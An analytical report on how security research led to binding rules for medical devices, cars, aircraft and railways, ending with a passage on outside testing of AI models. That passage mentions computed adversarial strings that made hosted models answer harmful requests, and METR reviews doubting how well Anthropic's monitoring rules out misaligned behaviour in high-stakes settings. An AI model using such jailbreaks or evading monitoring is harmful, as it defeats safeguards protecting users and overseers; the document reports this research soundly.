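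The pump is a cyber device because it contains software, has Bluetooth and could be vulnerable to attack, so Section 524B applies. The company should consider the security of the sensor, phone and server as well as the pump.

It starts with a threat model, an analysis of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. An attacker might record a dose command and replay it, imitate the sensor with false glucose readings, or break into the update server. Between 2008 and 2011, researchers demonstrated attacks much like the first two. The company then rates each threat by how easily someone could carry it out and how much harm it could do, without trying to predict how often it will happen.

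Next, it shows how the design deals with those threats. The FDA recommends that a device use cryptography to check who sent a command and to reject replayed recordings, much as Halperin and colleagues had proposed for implants. The agency also advises against using serial numbers as secret keys, because patients may disclose them. Barnaby Jack had controlled pumps after collecting their identification numbers by radio. For actions that could cause harm, the FDA suggests an additional physical step, such as pressing a switch on the device.

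The company draws diagrams of the system and explains how updates travel from the server to each pump. One diagram should cover attacks that could hurt many patients at once. For example, someone who took over the server might be able to send malicious software to every pump.

The software bill of materials would list the pump's Bluetooth software, among other components. In 2020, researchers disclosed SweynTooth, a set of Bluetooth flaws that affected many kinds of medical device. If similar flaws were disclosed again, the company could check the list to see whether its pump was affected. For each vulnerability the company already knows about, it should explain how it found the flaw, what the risk is and how it has reduced that risk.

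The submission should also include test results. Testers might send the pump malformed data to see whether it fails, then try to break in as an attacker would. The FDA wants to know how long they worked, what they found and how independent they were of the developers. The company can hire outsiders for this, but it is not required to give the pump to researchers it has not chosen.

If the company leaves out the component list or the disclosure plan, the FDA can refuse to accept the submission. If the submission is complete but the pump obeys unauthenticated dose commands, reviewers would probably ask for more evidence and could then find that the pump is not equivalent to the older pump. If the company protects the commands with a method the guidance does not mention, it can still get clearance by showing that the method works.

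Suppose the pump is on sale and a researcher reports a way to bypass its authentication. The company has to follow its disclosure plan and assess the report. Because the attack works and a wrong dose could kill, the company would almost certainly have to class the risk as uncontrolled. The law then requires it to make an update available as soon as possible. If it also warns customers within 30 days, distributes the fix within 60 days and meets the other conditions of the 2016 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the separate reporting duty. If it supplies no update, it commits a prohibited act under federal law. The FDA had no such statutory ground for action when Radcliffe reported that he could control his own pump.

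## 2022 to 2026: what changed once the requirements were binding

Device makers have had to meet Section 524B in new submissions since March 2023, and UN R155 has covered nearly every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024. Both rules have clearly changed what companies do. Device makers send the FDA far more evidence about security, and Porsche and Audi stopped selling several models in the EU. It is much harder to tell whether patients and drivers are safer, partly because many products in use are older than the rules.

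### How the FDA's reviews changed

FDA reviewers had looked at security before the law, but not systematically. According to PubK Group, the health department's inspector general found that the checklists for screening out incomplete submissions did not cover cybersecurity. The template that guided reviewers had no specific questions about it either, although reviewers often asked manufacturers for more information.

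The first effect that makers noticed was a wave of deficiency letters. The FDA uses these letters to list what is missing or unconvincing, and it stops the review until the maker answers. In *FDA is issuing deficiency letters*, Naomi Schwartz (2024) wrote that a large proportion of device makers received letters in 2023, with cybersecurity questions of a type and number not seen before. She was writing for Medcrypt, which sells security services to device makers and benefits if they worry about the letters.

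Blue Goat Cyber, another company in that business, read more than 30 FDA letters for its *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026). In 90% of them, the FDA had found gaps in the software bill of materials. Manufacturers usually provided the list but left out details such as the date when support for a component would end. Reviewers also refused to accept automated vulnerability scans in place of penetration tests. Because the 90% is a share of these letters, it doesn't show how many submissions had problems.

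Chris Reed, who works on cybersecurity policy at Medtronic, told a conference in 2025 that the FDA used to have to connect a security concern to a device's safety and effectiveness, which was often difficult. He said the "FDA can now just say you have bad cybersecurity" (Craven, 2025, *MedCon*). That goes further than the wording of the statute, but if a company as large as Medtronic reads the law this way, few smaller ones are likely to challenge that reading in court.

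There seems to be no public count of the submissions the FDA has refused or delayed over cybersecurity. The letters are good evidence that reviewers use their new power, but they don't show how often the FDA has kept an insecure device off the market.

### Advisories and safety notices

CISA publishes advisories about vulnerabilities in medical devices. According to Medcrypt's *What the Medical Device Industry Can Learn From Past Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosures* (2025), their monthly rate has risen 386% since the FDA's 2016 guidance but appears to have levelled off from 2022 to 2024. Medcrypt's *The 2025 Medical Cybersecurity Landscape* counts 23 advisories in 2025. Eleven of them (48%) concerned software for storing or viewing medical images, compared with about 18% of advisories in the previous six years.

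Medcrypt also found that 68% of advisories mention researchers, and that mentions of a patch fell 22% in a year "despite legal obligations under 524B". The fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke the law, because an advisory may concern an old device that the duty to supply updates doesn't cover.

The FDA's own safety notices about cybersecurity became rarer. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) lists 18 of them between June 2013 and January 2025. Thirteen date from 2018 to 2022 and only one is later than September 2022, although Menon describes a notable increase over time. The list omits the Symbiq notice of July 2015 and a letter of April 2023 about Illumina's DNA sequencing machines.

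Neither count measures security well. An advisory appears when somebody examines a product, finds a flaw and reports it, so the number can rise because devices are getting worse or because more people are looking. Fewer FDA notices could mean that there are fewer serious flaws or that the agency is leaving more of the warnings to CISA.

Disclosure programmes should now be nearly universal among companies with new connected devices, because the law requires a disclosure plan in every submission for such a device. It is less clear how well these companies treat the researchers who write to them.

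### The Contec patient monitor

Only one notice on Menon's list dates from after the law took effect. It concerned the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made monitor that displays a patient's heartbeat, temperature and blood pressure. According to *Contec CMS8000 patient monitors contain a hidden backdoor* (Paganini, 2025), an anonymous outside researcher reported three vulnerabilities in the monitor to CISA. When connected to the internet, it sent patients' data to an outside address. It also had a hidden function that could let someone bypass its security controls. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* gave the flaws a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once.

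On 30 January 2025 the FDA told patients and hospitals to unplug certain Contec and Epsimed patient monitors if they used them for remote monitoring, and otherwise to disconnect them from their networks. A false reading could lead a nurse to treat a healthy patient or ignore a sick one, but the agency knew of no injuries. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) also reports that some of the monitors had Wi-Fi or cellular connections that the agency had never authorised.

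Contec released a patch that July that removed the monitor's networking. This fixed the vulnerability, but staff could no longer read the monitor remotely.

Other researchers who examined the software disputed the word "backdoor", according to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*. They thought insecure design was a better explanation than a deliberate backdoor.

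The monitor came on the market around 2005, as Englert notes, so Section 524B did not apply to the original design. If Contec submitted the same monitor today, competent penetration testers would probably see the data leaving it. The documents alone might not reveal the connection. A maker that had made an honest mistake would probably show it in the diagrams, but one that wanted to hide it could leave it out.

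### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Several makers have since recalled products over cybersecurity. Edan began a voluntary recall of its iM3 patient monitor in October 2025, after the FDA wrote to the company about possible security problems, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1143-2026* (2026).

In January 2026 GE HealthCare began correcting software that displays X-rays and other scans, because it could expose users' login details on the workstation. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026) lists 40 affected units. The clearance number dates from 2012, so the original submission predates Section 524B by more than a decade. The current process would have a fair chance of catching this flaw, since makers now have to consider how someone might steal a password and must test their protections.

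In March, GE HealthCare started another recall, covering 24 CT scanners in the United States that relied on a server with an authentication flaw (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*). In November, Yesil (2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*) described a recall of imaging software in which attackers could take over an administrator's session and change or delete scans. Its maker, Intelerad, told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches. Whether the new law applied to either product depends on when its maker last changed it enough to need a new submission.

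The two GE recalls covered far fewer units than the 2017 recall of 465,000 pacemakers. This could mean that makers now act on smaller problems, but a handful of cases is too few to establish a trend.

### The Illumina settlement

The largest payment came under the False Claims Act, which is not specific to medical devices. The act lets the US government recover money from companies that make false claims for federal funds, and private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf for a share. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over DNA sequencing systems it had sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023.

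The government alleged that Illumina knowingly left cybersecurity out of the design and monitoring of the systems, gave its security staff too few resources, and falsely said that the software met recognised security standards. These were allegations only, with no finding of liability, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, started the case and received $1.9 million.

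Section 524B cannot have been the main basis for the case, because it was in force for only the last six months of the period. The company allegedly sold the systems to the government with poor security while claiming that they met the standards. Ignoring a voluntary standard can therefore become expensive once a company claims to follow it. Section 524B and the False Claims Act may also reinforce each other, since a maker must now make detailed statements about security to the FDA. Skadden's *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025) advises companies to check that their compliance claims are accurate, and Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) discusses the FDA's requirements and the False Claims Act together.

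An insider exposed Illumina and received a financial reward that outside researchers seldom get. She could also know what the company had not done, which is hard to learn by taking a machine apart.

### Car models withdrawn from the European Union

UN R155 had its most visible effect in the months before the July 2024 deadline. Newspapers and websites linked nine models being withdrawn from sale to the rule. In July 2024 S&P Global Mobility checked the list with its forecasters and confirmed five: the Porsche Macan, Boxster and 718 Cayman, and the Audi R8 and TT. Hogg (2024), in *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models*, also named the Volkswagen Up and Transporter T6.1 van, which are not among the five.

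The petrol Macan is the clearest case. Porsche told Autocar that it was ending EU sales of the car mainly because of the EU's General Safety Regulation, "to which the platform will not be converted" (*Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*). The model had been on sale since 2014, and Porsche had developed it before governments settled the details of the rule.

S&P Global Mobility estimated that making an existing model comply could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. That is a small sum for a large carmaker if the model has years of sales ahead. The expense is harder to justify for a sports car that sells in small numbers or is about to be replaced. Such cars make up most of the confirmed list, so the rule probably brought forward the end of models that had few years left.

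The withdrawals were also incomplete. Some limited-production versions of the 718 could stay on sale, according to The Drive. The Macan remained available in Britain, although a British official had helped lead the drafting of UN R155. Magzter's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* asked whether British buyers' cars would be more vulnerable to theft or hacking as a result. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan from the EU instead of building a compliant version, so there is no compliant car to compare with the British one.

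Outsiders also cannot easily learn whether authorities have refused or withdrawn approvals. An authority that refuses an approval notifies the other governments that apply the regulation, but the rule does not require it to tell the public. A carmaker could fail, correct its design and pass on the second attempt without any buyer knowing.

### What outsiders found in newer cars

In June 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found that they could control functions of millions of Kia cars using only a licence plate number. They used a commercial service to look up the car's identification number from its plate. A flaw in a Kia website then let them register as a dealer and add themselves as a user of the car. In about 30 seconds they could locate it, unlock it or start the engine. Kia repaired the flaw by mid-August, and the researchers published their findings in September.

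That November, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru website meant for employees. They could reset an employee's password without proving who they were, and the second login check ran only in the browser, where they could remove it. The site gave them control over the locks and ignition of connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and access to a year of each car's location history. Subaru fixed the flaws within a day.

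Both attacks went through the carmakers' web systems rather than the cars themselves. The Kia website served American dealers, so UN R155 did not apply to the cars involved. Subaru's system also covered Japan, where UN R155 was already compulsory for some new models, so the rule probably applied to some of the cars. The rule does cover attacks through a carmaker's servers, but an approval authority could easily miss a badly written password page.

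The Bluetooth case is closer to the flaws of 2011. PCA Cyber Security, a company that tests cars, found four vulnerabilities in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that the supplier OpenSynergy sells to carmakers. Combining them let the researchers run their own code on entertainment units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. Volkswagen replied that the attack worked only if the attacker was within a few metres, the ignition was on and the driver accepted the connection. It also said the attack did not reach the steering or brakes.

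The researchers told OpenSynergy about the flaws in May 2024, and it had patches ready that September. When the researchers published their findings in July 2025, some cars still didn't have the patches. UN R155 applied to new cars sold in the EU by then, but its duties on suppliers and repairs did not prevent a ten-month delay in getting a finished patch to drivers. If Volkswagen was right about the steering and brakes, though, its cars' internal networks were better separated than those the university teams attacked.

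Kia and Subaru responded far faster than General Motors had with OnStar, partly because a company can fix its own website in hours without modifying any cars. Still, both companies acted on reports from outside researchers without a recall and before any publicity.

### Objections to the rules in operation

Old equipment is the largest gap. Nastassia Tamari, who heads device cybersecurity at the FDA, told MedTech Dive in 2024 that nobody knows how many unsupported devices hospitals still use, and that the problem had "no answer right now". Some run on Windows 95. Kevin Fu, who had by then served as the FDA's acting head of device cybersecurity, compared them to systems "poured in concrete". Supporters say the law should keep new devices from ending up in the same state. That is reasonable, but a hospital may keep an expensive scanner for many years, so the benefit will arrive slowly. It will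 also arrive slowly for cars, since a Macan sold in June 2024 is still on the road.

Critics also suspect that the rules reward good paperwork. Reed said that when the FDA sent Medtronic a deficiency, the information was most often already in the file and the reviewer had not found it. His team now includes a table showing where to find each item, and deficiencies have become the exception. A company can get better at organizing its submissions without making a safer device. Axel Wirth of Medcrypt said that makers cannot assume every reviewer is a cybersecurity expert.

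On the other hand, Wirth had seen the FDA reject devices for using outdated encryption, which is a fault in the product. Mismatched documents can also reveal such a fault, because if the threat analysis describes a different system from the diagrams, the maker may have analysed the wrong one. Reviewers seem to be examining the substance more closely. Medcrypt's *Navigating the 2026 FDA Cybersecurity Landscape* (2026) reports that by March 2026 they were asking what makers had done about each weakness their testers found, and checking component lists against public databases of known flaws. Such work needs experienced staff, and Reuter (2026) noted in *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed’s The MedTech Conference* that the FDA's device centre was hiring again in October 2026 after significant staff losses.

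The requirements are probably hardest on small companies. Analysts at Moody's told MedTech Dive that small firms have fewer resources for security, and that the new requirements could raise development costs and lengthen reviews. Reed considered the FDA's requests "more than reasonable", but he speaks for one of the largest device makers in the world. The FDA makes allowances for low-risk devices and the EU gives small carmakers later deadlines, but small companies must still pay people who can analyse and test their products. Patients might still reasonably want a small company's insulin pump to be as hard to attack as a large company's.

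Another concern with cars is that a carmaker can apply to the most lenient approval authority. Authorities can object to one another's methods, but they don't publish their audits, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is more lenient than the rest.

### Whether the risk has fallen

A convincing evaluation would have the same testers attack similar products from before and after each rule and count the serious flaws in each. No such study appears to exist for either industry. Menon's paper describes the FDA's notices but does not test whether the law made devices safer, and the vendors' counts have no comparison group.

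Counting injuries would not help much either. Before the law, the FDA knew of no patient harmed through the vulnerabilities in its notices, so the figure could not fall. The attacks that do disrupt treatment usually start elsewhere. Wirth told MedTech Dive that a typical attacker is looking for any computer with old software and may not know it is a medical device. Chad Waters of ECRI, a patient safety organisation, described machines caught in the "blast radius" when criminals attack a hospital's network. If the hospital has to shut down that network, even a secure MRI scanner is of little use.

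In 2024, Fu was "cautiously optimistic" that the new American requirements would be good enough for five to ten years, because they describe the properties a device should have without prescribing particular technology. Most of the devices subject to those requirements have been on sale for less than three years, which is too short a time to test his prediction.

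## Which conditions turned findings into requirements

No single attack on an implant, pump or car led directly to a binding rule. The 2008 defibrillator study changed nothing at first. Later findings led to repairs, recalls or guidance, and the binding rules came years afterwards. The conditions that get one vulnerable product repaired may therefore differ from those that make a government change the rules for all such products.

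### Eight candidate conditions

Eight conditions appear often enough in these cases to be worth comparing:

- Other people can reproduce the finding on a product in use, so a regulator does not have to take the researcher's word for it.
- The physical danger is easy to see, for instance because a patient or a driver takes part in the demonstration.
- Researchers have legal room to test the product and publish what they find.
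- A trusted body, such as a government cyber agency, can receive the report and confirm it.
- A regulator has power over the product's sale or recall.
- Engineers know how to fix the problem, ideally with a published standard that a rule can cite.
- The researchers have allies inside government and the industry.
- A bill or an international negotiation is already under way, and new requirements can go into it.

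The table applies these conditions to six cases as they stood when each finding became public. The marks are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Condition | Implant, 2008 | GM, 2010 | Insulin pumps, 2011 | Hospira, 2015 | Jeep, 2015 | St. Jude, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding others can reproduce | Partly | By GM only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed at first |
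| Visible danger | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Legal room | Mostly | Unclear | Mostly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trusted body | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Later |
| Regulator with power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known remedy | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allies | Few | Few | Yes | Few | Yes | Few |
| Bill or negotiation | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
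| Outcome | No change | Slow fix | Guidance | Fix and FDA warning | Recall | Fix and recall |

In all six cases, including the one where nothing changed, a regulator had power over sale or recall. That power may be necessary, but it cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

Differences in legal risk do not explain the outcomes either. The 2008 team achieved the least, although it faced relatively little legal risk because the implant had no digital lock to break. But the table includes only published research, so it leaves out any research that legal risk prevented. Charlie Miller said other researchers were avoiding cars because of copyright law, and Volkswagen delayed one paper for two years. Legal risk probably reduced the number of findings more than it affected what regulators did with them.

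Speed seems to depend most on whether a workable remedy exists. Fiat Chrysler had an update ready when the Jeep story appeared, and St. Jude released its first update within five months. GM had no established way to update its cars and took almost five years to fix them. Medtronic could not adequately fix its old pumps with software, and patients were still using them in 2019. Pressure also matters, because a company that wants a remedy badly enough may find one, as GM eventually did.

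A finished standard was less important. According to GAO, the engineers' association SAE issued its first guidebook on car security in January 2016, six months after the Jeep recall. WP.29 adopted UN R155 a year before the ISO/SAE 21434 standard came out.

The 2008 implant research and the 2011 pump research are comparable because the FDA regulated both kinds of device and Medtronic made the implant and the best-known pumps. The implant study was stronger research, named the product and reached the national press, but it led to no action. After Jay Radcliffe's conference talk on the pumps, two members of Congress asked for an investigation within eleven days. Radcliffe had attacked a pump he wore himself, and Kevin Fu was already briefing a government advisory board on the same subject. The difference suggests that a visible patient and allies in government mattered more than the quality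 of the evidence. It could also mean that officials needed to hear about the problem more than once.

### Publicity: General Motors and Jeep

In both car cases, researchers broke in over the cellular network and reached the brakes, and NHTSA knew about the attack. The university team kept GM's name secret, and the company repaired its cars slowly and without a recall. Miller and Valasek named Jeep, and Fiat Chrysler filed a recall two days after the WIRED article. In *Modern Automotive Vulnerabilities* (2016), Stefan Savage, who had worked on the GM attack, attributed the responses of industry and government partly to different approaches to disclosure.

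Publicity was one difference, but by 2015 carmakers had also known about such attacks for five years, and Fiat Chrysler was already in trouble with NHTSA over earlier recalls.

The events of July 2015 are better evidence because they involve one company, one flaw and one regulator. NHTSA learned of the planned update six days before it asked for a recall. It made the request on the day the article appeared, one day after receiving the researchers' paper. Disclosure very probably caused the recall, but it did not lead to a binding American rule.

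### Institutions: the United States and the UN system

Type approval best explains why WP.29 wrote a binding rule and NHTSA did not. It gave authorities in Europe and Japan an existing review to which they could add security. The quality of the findings cannot explain the difference, because NHTSA and the governments in WP.29 had the same research, and an NHTSA official helped lead the UN drafting. South Korea, however, passed a binding law without type approval.

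Carmakers also had a commercial reason to accept a common rule. Of the 32 industry figures GAO interviewed, 13 named the cost of security as a challenge, and some doubted that carmakers could pass that cost on to buyers, as they do with convenience features. A carmaker that spends the money alone is at a disadvantage, but a rule makes its competitors spend it too.

Aviation allows a similar comparison within the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) belongs to the same department as NHTSA, but it certifies aircraft designs in advance. Where its general standards do not cover a new feature, it can issue a special condition, which is a binding rule for one design. According to the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the agency has used these for cybersecurity since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787. The applicant generally has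 to show that:

- the design isolates the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access or protects them against it;
- nobody can change the systems needed for safe flight, whether maliciously or by accident;
- procedures exist to keep these protections working in service.

The FAA imposed security requirements because aircraft were increasingly connected to outside networks. Its background account does not mention an attack by researchers. An agency with approval power could therefore impose such requirements without a public demonstration of an attack, more than a decade before Congress imposed them for medical devices.

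Turning those conditions into a general rule has been much slower. An expert group unanimously recommended one in 2016, and in 2018 Congress told the FAA to consider it. Europe's aviation regulator adopted its version in 2020, but the FAA only proposed one in August 2024. In June 2026 the FAA was still handling designs one at a time, in this case changes to the Boeing 757-200, and had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026).

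Approval power alone was also not enough to create requirements. The FDA could refuse devices throughout the period, but its cybersecurity recommendations stayed voluntary until Congress acted.

### Kingdon's policy windows

Political scientists have long studied why governments act on some problems and leave others alone for years. John Kingdon developed the best-known account from interviews with people in American health care and transport policy. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes its three "streams", which run largely independently of one another:

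- problems that people think the government should solve;
- proposals that experts have worked out;
- politics, including elections, lobbying and the public mood.

When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly. People who have been promoting a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can then get it onto the government's agenda.

Section 524B fits Kingdon's account well. By 2022, ransomware had made hospital security an urgent problem, and researchers and officials had spent years developing proposals such as component lists and coordinated disclosure. The political opportunity came from unrelated bills that Congress could hardly avoid passing. Kingdon's account helps explain why allies, known remedies and a suitable bill mattered, and why the law came so long after the research.

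In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress made penetration testing a condition of federal certification for voting machines. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026), the commission had required such tests since late 2022. The large annual bill gave Congress a chance to write this existing practice into law, much as it had written parts of the FDA's guidance into Section 524B.

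A proposal can get onto the agenda without becoming law. Signé describes later work that separates an "agenda window", in which a proposal takes shape, from a "decision window", in which politicians adopt it. The American car security bills reached only the agenda window.

Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than to test. Signé notes that its flexibility can make cases harder to compare. NHTSA had a well-known problem and, from 2020, a finished foreign rule to copy, but no binding American rule followed. Attributing that to politics may be right, but it does little more than restate the outcome.

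### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon also used the term "focusing event" for something that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) gives a narrower definition, in which a potential focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to leaders and the public at the same time. Birkland excludes events that the main participants can plan for advantage, such as a protest rally.

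By that definition none of the six cases qualifies. Nobody was known to have been hurt, and the researchers chose when to publish.

Kingdon's original definition of a focusing event was broader and included a powerful symbol that catches on. He thought such symbols reinforced something already happening instead of starting it. The Jeep losing power on a highway fits that description, because NHTSA was already studying car security and the senators had a bill ready to introduce.

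*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, helps explain why similar findings had different effects. Birkland found that an event's effect depends partly on who is already active in the field. In 2008 hardly any organised group was concerned with the security of medical devices. By 2015 the field included I Am The Cavalry, an FDA official responsible for the subject and several members of Congress who followed it.

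Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years after it. Within two years of Radcliffe's talk, the FDA had issued draft guidance. Within two years of the Jeep attack, NHTSA had issued its best practices and WP.29 had adopted a guideline. All three documents were voluntary. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a striking demonstration can produce guidance fairly quickly, while a binding rule needs something more. Birkland similarly concluded that disasters can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create policy by themselves.

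### Whether research only supplied the examples

A sceptic could argue that ransomware, automated driving and the wish for common trade rules would have led to the same requirements without the researchers, whose famous hacks only gave officials something to cite.

The sponsors of the PATCH Act based their case on ransomware attacks, which harmed hospitals in a way that no demonstration had. About one in five healthcare organisations that suffered a cyberattack reported a later rise in patient deaths, according to The Regulatory Review. UN R155 grew out of work on automated driving, and carmakers wanted one approval for many markets. The FAA's main reasons for its general rule are lower certification costs and consistency with Europe.

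Pipelines are the clearest example of an attack leading to binding requirements where research had not. Before 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees the security of American pipelines, had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for them and did not track who followed them. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led to a week-long shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the East Coast. TSA began issuing binding directives that same month, as GAO reported, and no research demonstration turned guidance into a requirement nearly as fast.

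TSA could move quickly because it already had emergency powers, but making a permanent rule has been harder. The agency proposed one in November 2024 and had not finished it by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* (2026).

The sceptic's account fits the early history of medical devices less well. In 2013, after the insulin pump demonstrations and four years before WannaCry, the FDA issued draft guidance telling manufacturers to consider deliberate attacks.

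Ransomware alone does not explain everything the requirements contain. TSA's first directives told pipeline companies to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their vulnerabilities and adopt protective measures, which are natural responses to ransomware. Section 524B requires a plan for coordinated disclosure, a much less obvious response, but one that researchers had been requesting for years.

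Real attacks and trade therefore probably explain most of why and when the rules became binding. Outside research better explains the FDA's first guidance and some of the specific duties, and it mattered more for medical devices than for cars.

### Train brakes: similar findings without a rule

Six cases are too few to isolate eight conditions, especially since several tend to occur together. The cases also influenced one another. Miller and Valasek chose publicity partly because the earlier university work had achieved less than they wanted. The cases are also famous, while few people ever hear about a flaw that a company quietly fixes after a private report. This makes publicity look more necessary than it may be.

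A sector where similar findings led to no rule would partly test these conditions, and American freight railways are a good candidate. A device on the last car of a train sends data to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. The messages carry a checksum, which is normally used to catch transmission errors and does not prove who sent them. An attacker can therefore forge a brake command with a software radio, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*. The defibrillator and the car networks had much the same weakness.

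SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* recounts the flaw's history, largely from the researcher Neil Smith's account. Somebody reported the flaw to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. Smith found it independently in 2012 and worked with ICS-CERT to get it fixed, but the association wanted real-world proof, not only laboratory proof. This was hard to provide because the railway regulator had no test track and the association allowed no tests, according to Tom's Hardware. A magazine published Smith's findings in 2016, and Eric Reuter presented the flaw at a hacker conference in 2018. CISA did not issue a public advisory until July 2025.

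FDD's *U.S. Rail Systems at Risk After Industry Ignored Decades-Old Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that in 2016 the association's head of security argued that the industry had never had "a cyber-driven derailment" outside testing. Device makers had made the same argument about harm to patients. CISA said widespread attacks were unlikely because an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. Smith maintained that someone could carry out the attack from a long distance with equipment costing less than $500. In 2023 attackers disrupted 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting a stop command on a different unencrypted radio system, so the general danger is real.

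The association chose a replacement protocol in May 2025 under pressure from CISA, not because a rule required it. About 70,000 devices need upgrading, and Smith said online that the new systems would not be ready before 2027, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Several of the eight conditions were present. Two researchers had found the flaw independently, a government body had received the report, the press had covered it, and engineers knew how to authenticate a radio message. But there was no cheap repair (Smith put the cost of replacement at more than $7 billion), no one had staged a dramatic demonstration on a moving train, and the researchers had few allies in the industry.

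Control of the standard may have mattered most. The association represents the railways that use the devices, and one of its committees maintains the protocol. A manufacturer such as Siemens builds equipment to that protocol and could not easily have changed it alone. Signé calls such an arrangement a "policy monopoly", in which one group controls both how people define a problem and who decides on it. Patients and car buyers could complain to a regulator independent of the manufacturer, but anyone who wanted to change this protocol had to persuade the railways' own association.

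The ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline led TSA to extend its binding cybersecurity directives to American railways within about a year. The directives impose duties such as planning and incident reporting. Two decades of reports about the railways' own brakes had not led to binding requirements.

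## AI, 2023 to 2026: whether outsiders may test models and have their findings heard

Researchers who tested pumps and cars could usually buy the product and work on it at home, as Billy Rios did with a $100 pump from eBay. Most leading AI models stay on their developers' computers, and researchers can reach them only through an account. Between 2023 and 2026, some developers opened channels for reports and gave a few invited evaluators deep access. Researchers without an invitation still had little legal protection and often did not know where to send a finding.

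People in the field tend to speak of flaws as well as vulnerabilities, because many problems with AI can arise without an attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. By this definition, a chatbot has a flaw if it gives dangerous mental health advice or leaks a customer's data.

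### Testing a model on the company's computers

A researcher who tests a hosted model sends prompts to the company's computers, which run the model and return its answers. The company can stop the testing at any time by closing the researcher's account. The researcher then can no longer check whether the company has fixed a flaw the researcher found. Fiat Chrysler had no such power over Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, because they owned the Jeep they tested.

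The company can also change the model overnight. This helps users, since a repair can reach all of them at once, while General Motors took almost five years to update its cars. But the researcher has no copy of the old version and may be unable to show a sceptic what it did. The model's name may also not be enough to identify what someone tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version, the mode and how the user reached the model, because Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products.

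The researcher sees only the model's answers. The company keeps the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. It also keeps the logs, which could show how often other users have had the same problem.

Testing an open-weight model is much more like testing the pump on the workbench. The developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model without an account, keep the same version for years and examine its inner workings. But if someone finds a flaw, the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

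Tests on open-weight models can also reveal flaws in hosted ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to compute strings of text that made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models, including the one behind ChatGPT. But flaws in open models do not always carry over, so hosted models still need their own tests.

### Evaluators whom the company invites

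Companies give some outsiders more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions work from them, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had much deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

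Reviewers invited by a company can still criticise its work. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the survey alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

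That October, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on whether its models might act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

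Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to its comments but kept their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism in this case. But a veto can influence reviewers even if it is never used, and a company that disliked the next review could still block it.

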